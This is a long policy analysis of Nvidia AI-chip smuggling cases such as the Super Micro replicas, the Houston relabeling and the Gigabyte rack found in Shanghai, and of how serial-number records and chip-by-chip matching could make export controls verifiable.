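Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld reported from the court docket. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. All but the obstruction count were in the March indictment. The plea agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

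Sun's guilty plea on those counts doesn't prove the charges against the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. In August the company denied that its current executives had known about the scheme.

### The Houston relabeling

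In a Houston case, smugglers allegedly disguised accelerators as ordinary goods. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) covers both guilty pleas by one group of defendants and allegations against another.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports more than 7,000 processors, which works out to roughly $23,000 each.

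The relabeling is part of the case against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, whom prosecutors charged with conspiring to smuggle goods. His case is separate from Hsu's plea. Prosecutors allege that Gong's partners obtained Nvidia processors through buyers who falsely claimed that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. They allege that workers at several American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist, and that the export papers described the processors as generic computer parts.

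CyberScoop, citing the court documents, reports that an undercover agent watched employees do this at a warehouse in New Jersey. One employee told investigators that Gong sent the instructions through an encrypted group chat and that the workers received cash. In February 2025, Commerce Department investigators had also seized a shipment of processor boards in Atlanta with false shipping information.

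Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran a Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, with conspiring to violate export controls. They allege he helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled processors for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Both men were in custody when the Department of Justice announced the case, and it stressed that they were presumed innocent.

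### A missing number and a false match

An officer who finds a gun with its number ground off may be unable to trace it, but knows that somebody wanted to hide its history. The damage is also evidence of a crime. When a number has been transferred from another item, the false item matches its record, so the inspector has no obvious reason to look further.

Suppose that an inspector arrives at a warehouse with a list of 2,107 servers, all of which have gone to China. If the smugglers have filled the warehouse with replicas that have no serial numbers, the inspector can match none of the 2,107 entries and will raise the alarm. If each replica has a sticker with one of the expected numbers, the result is:

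numbers on the list − numbers found in the warehouse = 2,107 − 2,107 = 0

The inspector has reconciled the list perfectly, even though every real server is missing. If each had eight accelerators, 16,856 accelerators would be missing. Better record-keeping would not help, because the list was already accurate. In the earlier example of 10,000 accelerators, reading the serial numbers exposed the 600 substitutes only because the middleman had left the old numbers on them.

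An inspection must test whether each serial number belongs to the object that carries it. This is less of a problem for guns, because the number is usually part of the frame and is hard to move to another gun. An accelerator's stored number and secret key are the equivalent of a gun's stamped frame, but an inspector who reads only the stickers checks neither.

The relabeling that prosecutors describe in the Gong case differs from both the blank gun and the replica server. Nothing would have looked missing at customs after the Nvidia label was removed, because the export papers described generic parts and an officer had no Nvidia number to look for. But the customers named in the purchase papers would not have had the processors, so anyone who asked them for the serial numbers could have discovered that the units were missing.

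### Which checks would have worked

The table applies four checks to the two smuggling cases, as prosecutors describe them, and to a recycled chip. It assumes that the inspector chooses the unit and tests it in person.

| Check | Super Micro replicas | Houston relabeling | Used chip sold as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering the unit on | Yes, because the replicas did not work | Yes, because Nvidia's software would show the model | Rarely, because the chip still works |
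| Attestation | Yes, because a replica has no valid key | Yes, because the result gives the model | Only if the buyer knows the ID of the unit it ordered |
| Tamper-evident labels | Yes for moved stickers, perhaps not for copies | Only if the officer knew which label to expect | Only if the original label identified the chip |
| The same number in two places | Only if somebody had recorded the real servers elsewhere | No, because nobody declared the numbers at export | Only if the chip had its own number and an earlier record |

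The simplest test for replicas is to plug in a server. A genuine server's management controller normally starts, whereas a non-working copy would show nothing. If all the servers in the warehouse were replicas, testing any one of them would have exposed the fraud.

If replicas have replaced only some of the servers, an inspector who tests just one may pick a genuine one. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 processors had entered China, according to EconoTimes. If replicas of those 74 had been placed among the other 56, an inspector who tested one server at random would have had a 43 percent chance (56 ÷ 130) of missing the fraud.

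A more careful forger could build a replica with enough working electronics to light up and display a list of serial numbers. Attestation would catch this if the inspector had cut the machine off from outside networks, because the replica would have no accelerator to sign the inspector's challenge. But attestation takes more preparation, since servers stored in boxes need suitable power and trusted software before their accelerators can sign a challenge. A buyer can also plausibly object to strangers unpacking and starting up new equipment. The inspector could then ask to see servers that are already running, since a company that has really installed $2.5 billion worth of them in data centers should have many.

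The difficulty with the Houston goods was knowing which box to inspect. An officer would have identified a relabeled processor within minutes by connecting it to a computer with Nvidia's software, and reading an original mark on the board might have been enough if the workers had left one. But customs officers don't test ordinary computer parts this way, so they would need another reason for suspicion, such as an unknown brand name or a value too high for generic parts.

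Tamper-evident labels tear or leave a visible pattern when peeled off. They cost little, and an inspector can check them with the power off. If the stickers on the Super Micro replicas had been tamper-evident labels taken from real servers, they should have arrived damaged. But a counterfeiter may be able to print a convincing new label, as the false Cisco equipment suggests, and repairs can damage a genuine one. So these labels are more useful for choosing which machines to power on than for deciding that a machine is genuine.

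Checking for duplicate serial numbers takes no equipment at the site. According to a Department of Justice indictment involving Apple's trademarks, every genuine iPhone has a serial number and a separate mobile identity number, both unique to that phone. If two phones show the same identity number, at least one of them is false. The same check works for accelerators only if both units appear in somebody's records, and the owner of a diverted server in China has no reason to report its number. A repair request might have revealed the number, but in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026), Nvidia said that it provides no service or support for unlawfully diverted systems. This policy makes smuggled servers less attractive, but it also gives their owners less reason to reveal the numbers.

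Searching for one object with two numbers might have worked better against the replicas, because some of those in the December inspection had allegedly been displayed in August. If Super Micro's auditors had attached their own numbered seals to the cases in August and recorded which seal went with which server, the mismatch would have exposed any replica that had a different server's sticker in December. For this to work, the auditors would have had to share their list with the Commerce Department and visit the warehouse themselves instead of accepting photographs.

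## Where do records break between the chip maker and the data center?

A genuine serial number is useful only if someone recorded who held the accelerator. An accelerator can pass through five or six companies before anyone switches it on. Each company keeps some record of the sale, but many records list only a model and a quantity, and no company or government holds all of them.

### The sales routes

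Some customers buy accelerators directly from Nvidia (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Others buy complete servers from makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The rest go through distributors, wholesalers that mostly sell to resellers. There are only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but resellers are numerous, often small, and spread around the world.

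The buyer may not own the building where the accelerators end up. A cloud company owns servers and rents out computing time on them. A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own servers.

The table follows an accelerator along the longest of these routes. The entries on export documents come from Avellar and Grunewald. The other entries are partly inferred from ordinary business practice, which varies between companies.

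| Handover | Main records | Who holds them | Serial numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer to server maker | Invoice, shipping and warranty records | Both companies | Probably, for each module |
| Server maker to distributor or large customer | Invoice, packing list, record of the parts in each server | Mainly the server maker | Usually for the server, and probably for its modules |
| Export | License papers, export filing, air waybill or bill of lading | Exporter, carrier and government agencies | Mostly quantities |
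| Distributor to reseller | Purchase order, invoice, warehouse log | Both companies | Varies |
| Reseller to cloud company | Invoice, statement of intended use | Both companies | Varies, and a small reseller may list only the model |
| Cloud company to colocation site | Receiving log, plan of the racks | The cloud company, and perhaps the site operator | In the cloud company's inventory, if it keeps one |
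| Cloud company to final user | Contract, account and usage records | The cloud company | No, because the accelerator does not move |

Serial numbers are most likely to go missing from the records at the border and at small resellers. A company that exports accelerators from the United States must file the shipment's details electronically before the shipment leaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can see these filings. But a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia would not normally produce a US filing, so BIS would have to get the information from the companies or the two governments.

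The records BIS holds give quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records add up past shipments and don't show what is at a site today. The general American rule on export records doesn't require companies to keep inventory logs either. But under one program, data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep such logs and report twice a year.

Purchase dates can be missing too. In April 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. Reuters couldn't establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023.

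### Who is liable after a resale

Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a seller may not deliberately avoid finding out. An order for hundreds of servers from a company with no data center would presumably count as a warning sign.

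A foreign reseller is also liable, because American export law applies to controlled goods wherever they go. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that American officials can trace chips through foreign companies' records without formal agreements between governments.

The knowledge standard gives sellers little reason to track their products after a sale. Asking questions at the time of sale is usually enough to comply, and a server maker that later asks where each rack is may learn something that obliges it to stop selling to a good customer.

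Sellers add conditions of their own. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to share some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Gigabyte requires buyers to promise in writing that they won't divert its servers. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a seller can't learn from a signed pledge where a rack goes after delivery.

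### Repairs, returns and used accelerators

Even an honest data center's list of serial numbers will eventually differ from the exporter's. When a module fails under warranty, the data center sends it back and receives another with a different number. The warranty claim should link the two numbers, but usually only the customer and the repairer see it. An inspector who has only the exporter's list will find one number missing and one unexpected, just as if someone had smuggled the original module out and put another in its place.

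Suppose a data center has 10,000 accelerators and replaces 3 percent of them in a year. Even with no smuggling, 300 serial numbers would then be missing and 300 unexpected ones would be present. Two years of ordinary repairs could produce a mismatch about as large as the middleman's 600 swapped units in the earlier example.

The returned module also needs a record, because the maker may scrap it, or repair it and send it to a different customer in another country. A smuggler can claim that a diverted module was scrapped, since an inspector would find it missing either way. An owner who claims to have scrapped 50 modules should therefore have to produce either the remains or a verifiable certificate from a recycler.

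Second-hand sales cause a bigger break. A data center that upgrades may sell its old accelerators in bulk to a broker, who resells them in smaller lots. The maker has no part in these sales, so its records stop at the first buyer, as most American gun traces do. American export law still covers the used accelerators, but a small broker may not know this or may not ask what the buyer wants them for.

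### A rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators was in a Shanghai data center. American rules restrict the export of these accelerators to China. Bloomberg identified the accelerators from serial numbers in Chinese documents, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne.

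Chinese records describe a GB300 NVL72, a rack from the Blackwell generation, as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The records include serial numbers because a lender wants to know exactly which machine it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. The owner of a smuggled server normally has no reason to disclose its serial number, but the loan gave this rack's owner a reason to do so.

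Gigabyte then searched its sales records. On 30 November its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said the company had traced the numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It finished the search within three days of Bloomberg's report. That is faster than the average American gun trace, but Gigabyte only had to search its own records.

The trace showed who bought the equipment from Gigabyte and roughly when. It also confirmed that a server maker can link a serial number to a customer a year after the sale. According to EconoTimes, Gigabyte says it shipped the racks under an export license, so the sale apparently went through an official check that gave no lasting control over where the racks went.

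Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, and it did not name the customer. The customer may have sent the rack to China itself, sold it to someone who did, or lost it in some other way. The next step in a firearms trace would be to ask the customer for its records, but no government had announced such a request by then. Gigabyte said neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

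It is also not certain that the rack in Shanghai is the one Gigabyte sold. *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP story carried by Deccan Chronicle the same day, reports that the company was still investigating this. Gigabyte matched a number in a document, and no inspector has reported reading the number off the machine or authenticating its accelerators. A dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it doesn't have, but an invented serial number would be unlikely to match a real Gigabyte server. Whoever wrote the number down had therefore probably seen the rack or its papers.

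The discovery depended on chance, because if the owner had paid in cash, the number might never have appeared in a public record and Gigabyte would have had no reason to look it up. The loan records may still lead to more equipment. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment, much of it at the same data center, that a group of linked companies had used to raise money. But after the publicity, other borrowers will probably be more careful about what they disclose.

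### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

The companies that pledged the equipment have links to a former owner of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Shipping records from a trade-data company show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a unit of Gigabyte. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shipping records can connect a supplier with a buyer, but they don't show where a particular rack is now.

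Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rented space in data centers and brought its own servers. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later, the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips the two companies had imported had left the country. It added that its data center visits had been routine and had not cleared anyone, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). By 19 November the government was planning to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, Alhadjri and Zain reported from parliament in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

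Malaysia's permit records will be of limited help with this review. Since July 2025 a company has needed a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it, but it needs none to bring them in. The permits therefore cover only chips that somebody admitted were leaving. To know what should still be in the country, officials need all three figures on the right of this equation:

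chips that should be in Malaysia = chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

Customs declarations should give some idea of imports, but they may describe the goods only as servers. Teoh reports that Malaysian data centers also don't have to disclose their end users.

Some shipments pass through a country without formally entering it. On 15 October customs officers found 30 servers with more than $12 million worth of AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipment was on its way from one Asian country to another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. An import list would probably have missed these servers, because goods can pass through such a zone without an ordinary import declaration.

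Singapore prosecutors charged an executive over suspicious purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server had eight, the case would involve 7,336 accelerators. Singapore had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, since 2025, and complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States. Malaysia's prime minister said that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent his country a formal request. By these accounts, three governments were looking at the same group of companies but had exchanged little information.

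The Taiwanese case involves 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. If one buyer ordered all 130, its purchase record would look the same for those 74 as for the other 56. To tell them apart, investigators would need a later record of where each server went.

Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted accelerators. If the auditors start from Megaspeed's own inventory, they may find everything on it and still miss any accelerators the company left off. The sales records of Nvidia and the server makers would be a better starting point, since Megaspeed doesn't control them.

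In late November, the United States added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, without waiting for the audit, according to *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026).

### The November 2026 license rule

On 19 November a new American rule took effect for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to these countries now needs an American license. This includes re-exports from third countries, such as a Taiwanese company's shipments to Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the government receives certain reports.

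The rule should give BIS a record of many sales it might not have seen before. But a license application describes what a buyer intends to do, and the Shanghai rack apparently left Gigabyte under a license too. The rule's summary doesn't mention serial numbers. If the reports on exempt sales contain only quantities, they will have the same weaknesses as totals in the arms trade.

Another part of the rule makes more companies liable. It requires a license to supply chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of a BIS performance measure, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data center starts serving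 such customers later, even if its current owner took no part in the original purchase. Buying accelerators second-hand therefore doesn't exempt an owner from the rule.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. It has also threatened import restrictions and stricter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to keep better records.

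### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled accelerators, partly because the records needed to calculate one don't exist. One report from 2025 put the value of Nvidia chips smuggled into China at $1 billion in three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. At the roughly $23,000 per accelerator in the Houston case, $1 billion would buy about 43,000. The servers seized in Kuala Lumpur were worth about $400,000 each, or $50,000 per accelerator if each held eight, and $1 billion would buy 20,000 at that price.

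Export controls are meant to limit what China can build, and 20,000 accelerators would fill a large data center. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in keeping the rules loose, calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket". This is fair as a comparison with its own sales. The company sold about $41 billion worth of data-center products in the three months to July 2025, so $1 billion in smuggled chips would be about 2.5 percent of that.

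The China Telecom case shows why counting chips is hard. Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 restricted B300 accelerators in the company's network but couldn't determine their physical location. Without serial numbers, nobody could ask a server maker who had bought them.

### What licensing does for guns

Besides recording every gun, a licensed American dealer must let ATF inspect its books and stock, and must report a lost or stolen gun within 48 hours of noticing. An inspector can compare the stock with the books, and the dealer has to explain any gun that is listed as in stock but missing from the shop. Chip resellers seem to have no general duty like this.

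The weak point is inspection, which ATF carries out at each business only about once every 15 years. Congress has also barred ATF from requiring dealers to take an annual inventory, so a dishonest or careless dealer's guns may be missing for years before anybody counts them.

A straw buyer buys a gun in their own name for someone else, often a person who couldn't pass the background check. This is a federal crime, but a dealer who does everything right may still record the wrong person as the owner. When police find the gun, the trace succeeds but identifies the straw buyer rather than the person who received the gun.

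The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly played the same role. Licensing the seller would not have exposed this, because the company existed and had leases, allegedly false, showing it had room for the servers. Better customer checks might have helped, but a well-prepared front company can pass many of them.

But a straw buyer of AI chips is easier to catch afterwards than a straw buyer of guns. Someone who bought a pistol five years ago can say he sold it at a gun show, and many states don't require him to have kept a record of the sale. A company that bought 917 servers must have put them somewhere with a lot of power and cooling, so it can reasonably be expected to show them or name whoever has them now.

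### Would a license for chip resellers close the gap?

A useful license would require resellers to list the serial number of every accelerator in each purchase and sale, and to report any that are lost, returned or scrapped. Nvidia and the server makers could sell only to license holders. The United States can't impose a business license in Malaysia, but it could make registration with BIS a condition of receiving the chips.

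In the Shanghai case, such a duty would have required the Malaysian customer to show investigators either the rack or a record naming the next holder. If it could do neither, BIS could have penalized it for the missing record without proving that it knew the rack was going to China. A missing record is much easier to prove than knowledge, and the duty would give a reseller a good reason to ask who its buyers are.

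Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to use documents to follow every chip through every sale. They propose tracing a random sample instead, but rate even this as having low effectiveness because companies can forge papers and hide their owners. Their objection about feasibility applies mainly to today's scattered invoices and shipping papers. Following a chip would be much easier if every reseller had to record the same few details in the same format. Forgery would still be a problem, since a smuggler could record a sale to a company that exists only on paper.

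The license's usefulness would then depend on inspections. Without frequent checks, a smuggler could register a company, trade for a year and close it before anybody visited. There are probably far fewer chip resellers than licensed gun businesses, and each sale is worth far more, so regular visits should be affordable in principle. But most of the resellers are abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, although no such system exists yet.

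Lenders might help enforce record-keeping. Banking executives told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled in November, and one said that no lender would lend to a company under American investigation. A data center that can account for every accelerator should find it easier to borrow, so honest companies may accept a duty to keep records more readily than gun dealers have.

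The duty would also have to cover buyers that don't plan to resell. If only chip resellers needed a license, a data center could buy accelerators for its own use, sell them a month later and leave no record of where they went, as a private gun owner can.

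## How would records be matched chip by chip, and would it work for millions of chips?

Chip-by-chip matching needs lists of identifiers, but American export law mostly requires quantities.

### What American records contain today

eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements* lists the required fields in the electronic filing for each shipment. They include the exporter, the foreign recipient, the destination country, a description of the goods, their quantity, value and weight, and any export license number. The exporter may add the number of the shipping container or its seal. The only goods with a field for an individual item's number are used vehicles. The exporter of an old pickup truck must therefore report its vehicle identification number, while the exporter of a $400,000 server reports a quantity of one.

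The filing names an "ultimate consignee", who may not be the final user. If the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter doesn't know the end user, the reseller counts as the ultimate consignee. The exporter must say whether the consignee is a reseller, so BIS could at least pick out the shipments of accelerators whose final destination nobody has declared.

Licenses can also depend on totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed an American company to apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China if its shipments there stayed at or below half of what it had shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to check the performance of every shipment, but could test only a sample. BIS can check the 50 percent limit without knowing any serial numbers.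 But the laboratory has the chips just before export, which would be a convenient time to record their serial numbers.

Exporters must keep records as well as file them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be retained* includes contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records, some of which may contain serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors compare the license with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving report. BIS already has the power to do this, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. Because this check compares totals, it would miss chips that had been swapped for others.

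The November 2026 rule requires reports on exempt sales to American-headquartered buyers. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file these reports. Requiring serial numbers in them would be a fairly small change and could improve the records.

BIS gets more detail from the data centers it has approved in advance, a category it created in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Twice a year, these data centers report their current inventory of the controlled items they received, with the dates and the names of the recipients, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Companies that re-export chips to these data centers must also report twice a year, giving quantities, values and any intermediate recipients, so BIS receives reports on some shipments from both the sender and the recipient.

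The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone further. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but its record-keeping terms are still a useful model. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces them. Each February and August, an approved company would have had to account for its chips at every facility, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It would also have had to check its inventory on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. These terms cover most of a chip's life, but they specify "quantities and types", not serial numbers.

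### A minimal record

A record for matching needs only six pieces of information. This invented entry describes the arrival of one accelerator:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chip ID | Device certificate 7F3A |
| Parent ID | Module M-1650726 |
| Event | Import |
| Parties | From Exporter Ltd to Importer Ltd |
| Place | Bonded warehouse 4, State B |
| Date | 14 April 2026 |

The chip ID should identify the processor package, and the parent ID links it to a number that somebody can read from the outside. The recorded location should be a particular building. The November rule limits Chinese customers' computing power in a single data center or across several linked ones, so BIS needs to know which chips are in which buildings to tell who has exceeded the limit. The record can omit the price and the customer's use of the chip.

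The following events should each produce an entry:

| Event | Who reports it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip factory and packaging plant | Shows that the chip exists |
| Assembly | Server maker | Links the chip to a module, server or rack |
| Sale or transfer | Seller and buyer | Shows who is responsible for the chip |
| Export | Exporter | Starts the deadline for its arrival |
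| Import | Importer | Confirms that it arrived |
| Storage | Warehouse or owner | Explains why it is not in use |
| Installation or removal | End site | Gives its current building |
| Repair or replacement | Owner and repairer | Links the old chip to the new one |
| Loss or theft | Last holder | Starts an investigation |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Closes the record |

The buyer and the seller should both report each sale, and the seller should remain responsible for the chips until the buyer confirms receipt. A reseller could then no longer avoid responsibility by naming a company that never received anything, though it could still use a front company that confirms whatever it is told to.

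The records would be easy to store. If five million chips each produce ten 200-byte entries a year, those entries take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Getting companies to submit the records is harder, especially after the first sale. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, estimated that Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market and that the government could register chips at manufacture by working with only two or three American companies. Most other designers sold computing time on their chips instead of the chips. But making foreign companies report sales to each other would require a drastic expansion of American law abroad, which Convergence Analysis expected allies to resist.

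### Matching the lists

Suppose that the exporter, importer and end site have each submitted a list. Matching could proceed as follows:

1. A computer uses the parent IDs to replace every rack and server number with the IDs of the chips inside.
2. It looks for IDs that appear twice in the same list, or that no maker ever issued.
3. It compares the lists and sets aside the chips that appear in all three.
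4. It sets aside missing chips whose deadlines have not yet passed.
5. It sends each remaining ID to the company that should have reported it. The company can correct its list if it supplies evidence, such as a new scan of the chip.
6. Investigators receive the IDs that nobody can explain, with the name of the last company that confirmed having each chip.

Each result can have innocent or guilty causes:

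| Result | Innocent causes | Guilty causes |
|---|---|---|
| In all three lists | The chip is where it should be | Somebody put its number on a replica, or moved it after the site reported |
| Exported but not imported | It is still in transit, or the importer missed it or recorded only the server | Somebody diverted it on the way, or the importer hid it |
| Imported but not installed | It is a spare, is waiting for power, or went back to the maker | The importer sold it or sent it abroad secretly |
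| Installed but never exported | It is a warranty replacement, or the exporter left it off the list | It entered through smugglers, or somebody substituted it for another chip |
| Installed in two places | It moved and the old site did not report its removal, or someone mistyped another chip's number | Somebody copied its number to hide a missing chip |

A smuggled chip will usually appear as a missing serial number rather than an unexpected one, because a secret data center in China won't submit a list of its chips. For example, if a Malaysian importer had reported the Shanghai rack's arrival and then sent the rack to China, its 72 accelerators would have appeared as imported but not installed.

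That result is also the easiest for an honest company to produce. A new data center may wait months for a power connection while its servers sit in boxes. The records therefore need a separate entry for chips in storage, with a limit on how long they can stay there. Storage sites would sometimes need a visit as well, because the Super Micro replicas were allegedly in storage too.

A mistyped serial number tends to create two unmatched records. If an importer enters 1650762 instead of 1650726, one exported chip seems to be missing and another seems to have arrived without an export record. Software can flag the two records as a possible match, but investigators shouldn't accept it without a new scan, because a smuggler could choose substitutes with similar numbers.

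### Five million chips a year

Public figures suggest that Nvidia alone makes several million accelerators a year. Its data-center sales were $41 billion in the three months to July 2025, or $164 billion a year at that rate. That would buy 3.3 million accelerators at the $50,000 price in the Kuala Lumpur case, or 7.1 million at the $23,000 price in the Houston case. The true number was probably towards the lower end of this range or below it, because the sales include networking equipment.

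In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company expected to ship 20 million GPUs from its Blackwell and Rubin generations by the end of 2026. He apparently counted the two dies in each accelerator separately, so the figure would mean about 10 million accelerators in roughly two years, or about five million a year. Many of them stay in the United States, so assuming five million exports a year makes for a demanding test of record matching.

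Assume that each of the three lists has an error for one chip in 1,000, and that the errors are independent:

5,000,000 chips × 3 lists × 0.001 = 15,000 chips with an error

If smugglers also divert 10,000 chips that year, 25,000 chips fail to match, 60 percent of them because of clerical mistakes. The assumed rate of one error in 1,000 may also be too low. If chip records went missing at the 1.4 percent rate estimated earlier for American gun businesses, about 207,000 chips would fail to match by mistake.

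The problem is smaller than it looks from the global total, because investigators would see which companies the mismatches came from. An importer of 10,000 chips would have about 30 mismatches from clerical errors, and rarely more than 50. The middleman in the earlier example, who swapped 600 of 10,000 chips, would raise the importer's total to around 630. To stay hidden among ordinary errors, smugglers would have to take perhaps ten chips from each such importer, so they would need a thousand importers to collect 10,000 chips.

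Chips in transit cause a bigger mismatch. If each spends 30 days between the exporter's list and the importer's, the number unmatched at any moment is:

5,000,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 411,000 chips

This is 41 times the number of chips smugglers divert in a year. Flying the chips would help by shortening the gap to seven days, which would leave about 96,000 unmatched.

Repairs would add more mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. This is well below the 3 percent in the earlier repair example, although one small fleet may not be typical of larger or newer systems. At 0.45 percent, five million installed chips would need 22,500 replacements a year, again more than the 10,000 diverted, but repair entries would explain these mismatches.

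### Racks and deadlines

Reading one number for a whole rack greatly reduces the number of cases. If all five million accelerators traveled in racks of 72, there would be about 69,400 racks. With the same error rate:

69,400 racks × 3 lists × 0.001 ≈ 208 racks with an error

Those 208 racks still contain about 15,000 accelerators, but investigators have only 208 discrepancies to resolve, and a rack that weighs more than a ton is easier to find than 72 loose modules. If smugglers took whole racks, the 10,000 diverted chips would fill about 139 of them.

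Records that list only rack numbers would not show whether modules had been swapped inside a rack. Customs could scan rack numbers, but the server maker and the end site should both list individual chips. Software can generate the end site's list, which should prevent typing errors, but the list may omit whole servers that were switched off at the time.

To allow for chips in transit, a missing entry would count as a mismatch only after a deadline had passed. The importer might have 45 days after export to report a chip's arrival, and the end site 90 days after that to report it as installed or stored. About 13,700 chips leave each day in this example. If 1 percent miss the first deadline, 137 become overdue each day, or about two racks' worth.

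A deadline gives smugglers time to move chips before anyone is alerted. A chip that disappears on its first day in transit would trigger no alarm for 45 days, and by then it could be running in another country. A shorter deadline would expose the disappearance sooner but would also produce more false alarms from late flights and customs delays. BIS could set deadlines by route, since a shipment by air from Taiwan to Malaysia needs less time than one by sea to Brazil.

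Late racks would add about 694 cases a year to the 208 errors and 139 diversions, for a total of 1,041. If each case took one person a working day to resolve, about five people could handle them all. If all the chips traveled in eight-accelerator servers, there would be nine times as many cases, requiring about 42 people. Neither estimate includes inspectors or people to run the computers, but both are much smaller than the staff of 356 at the American gun tracing center.

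The extra work for exporters should also be modest. BIS estimates that an electronic export filing takes three minutes, and a large server maker probably already has the serial numbers it would need to attach in its software.

Checking roughly where chips are could also help keep the end site's list up to date. A server at a known location would time each chip's attestation reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request has come from at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in China.

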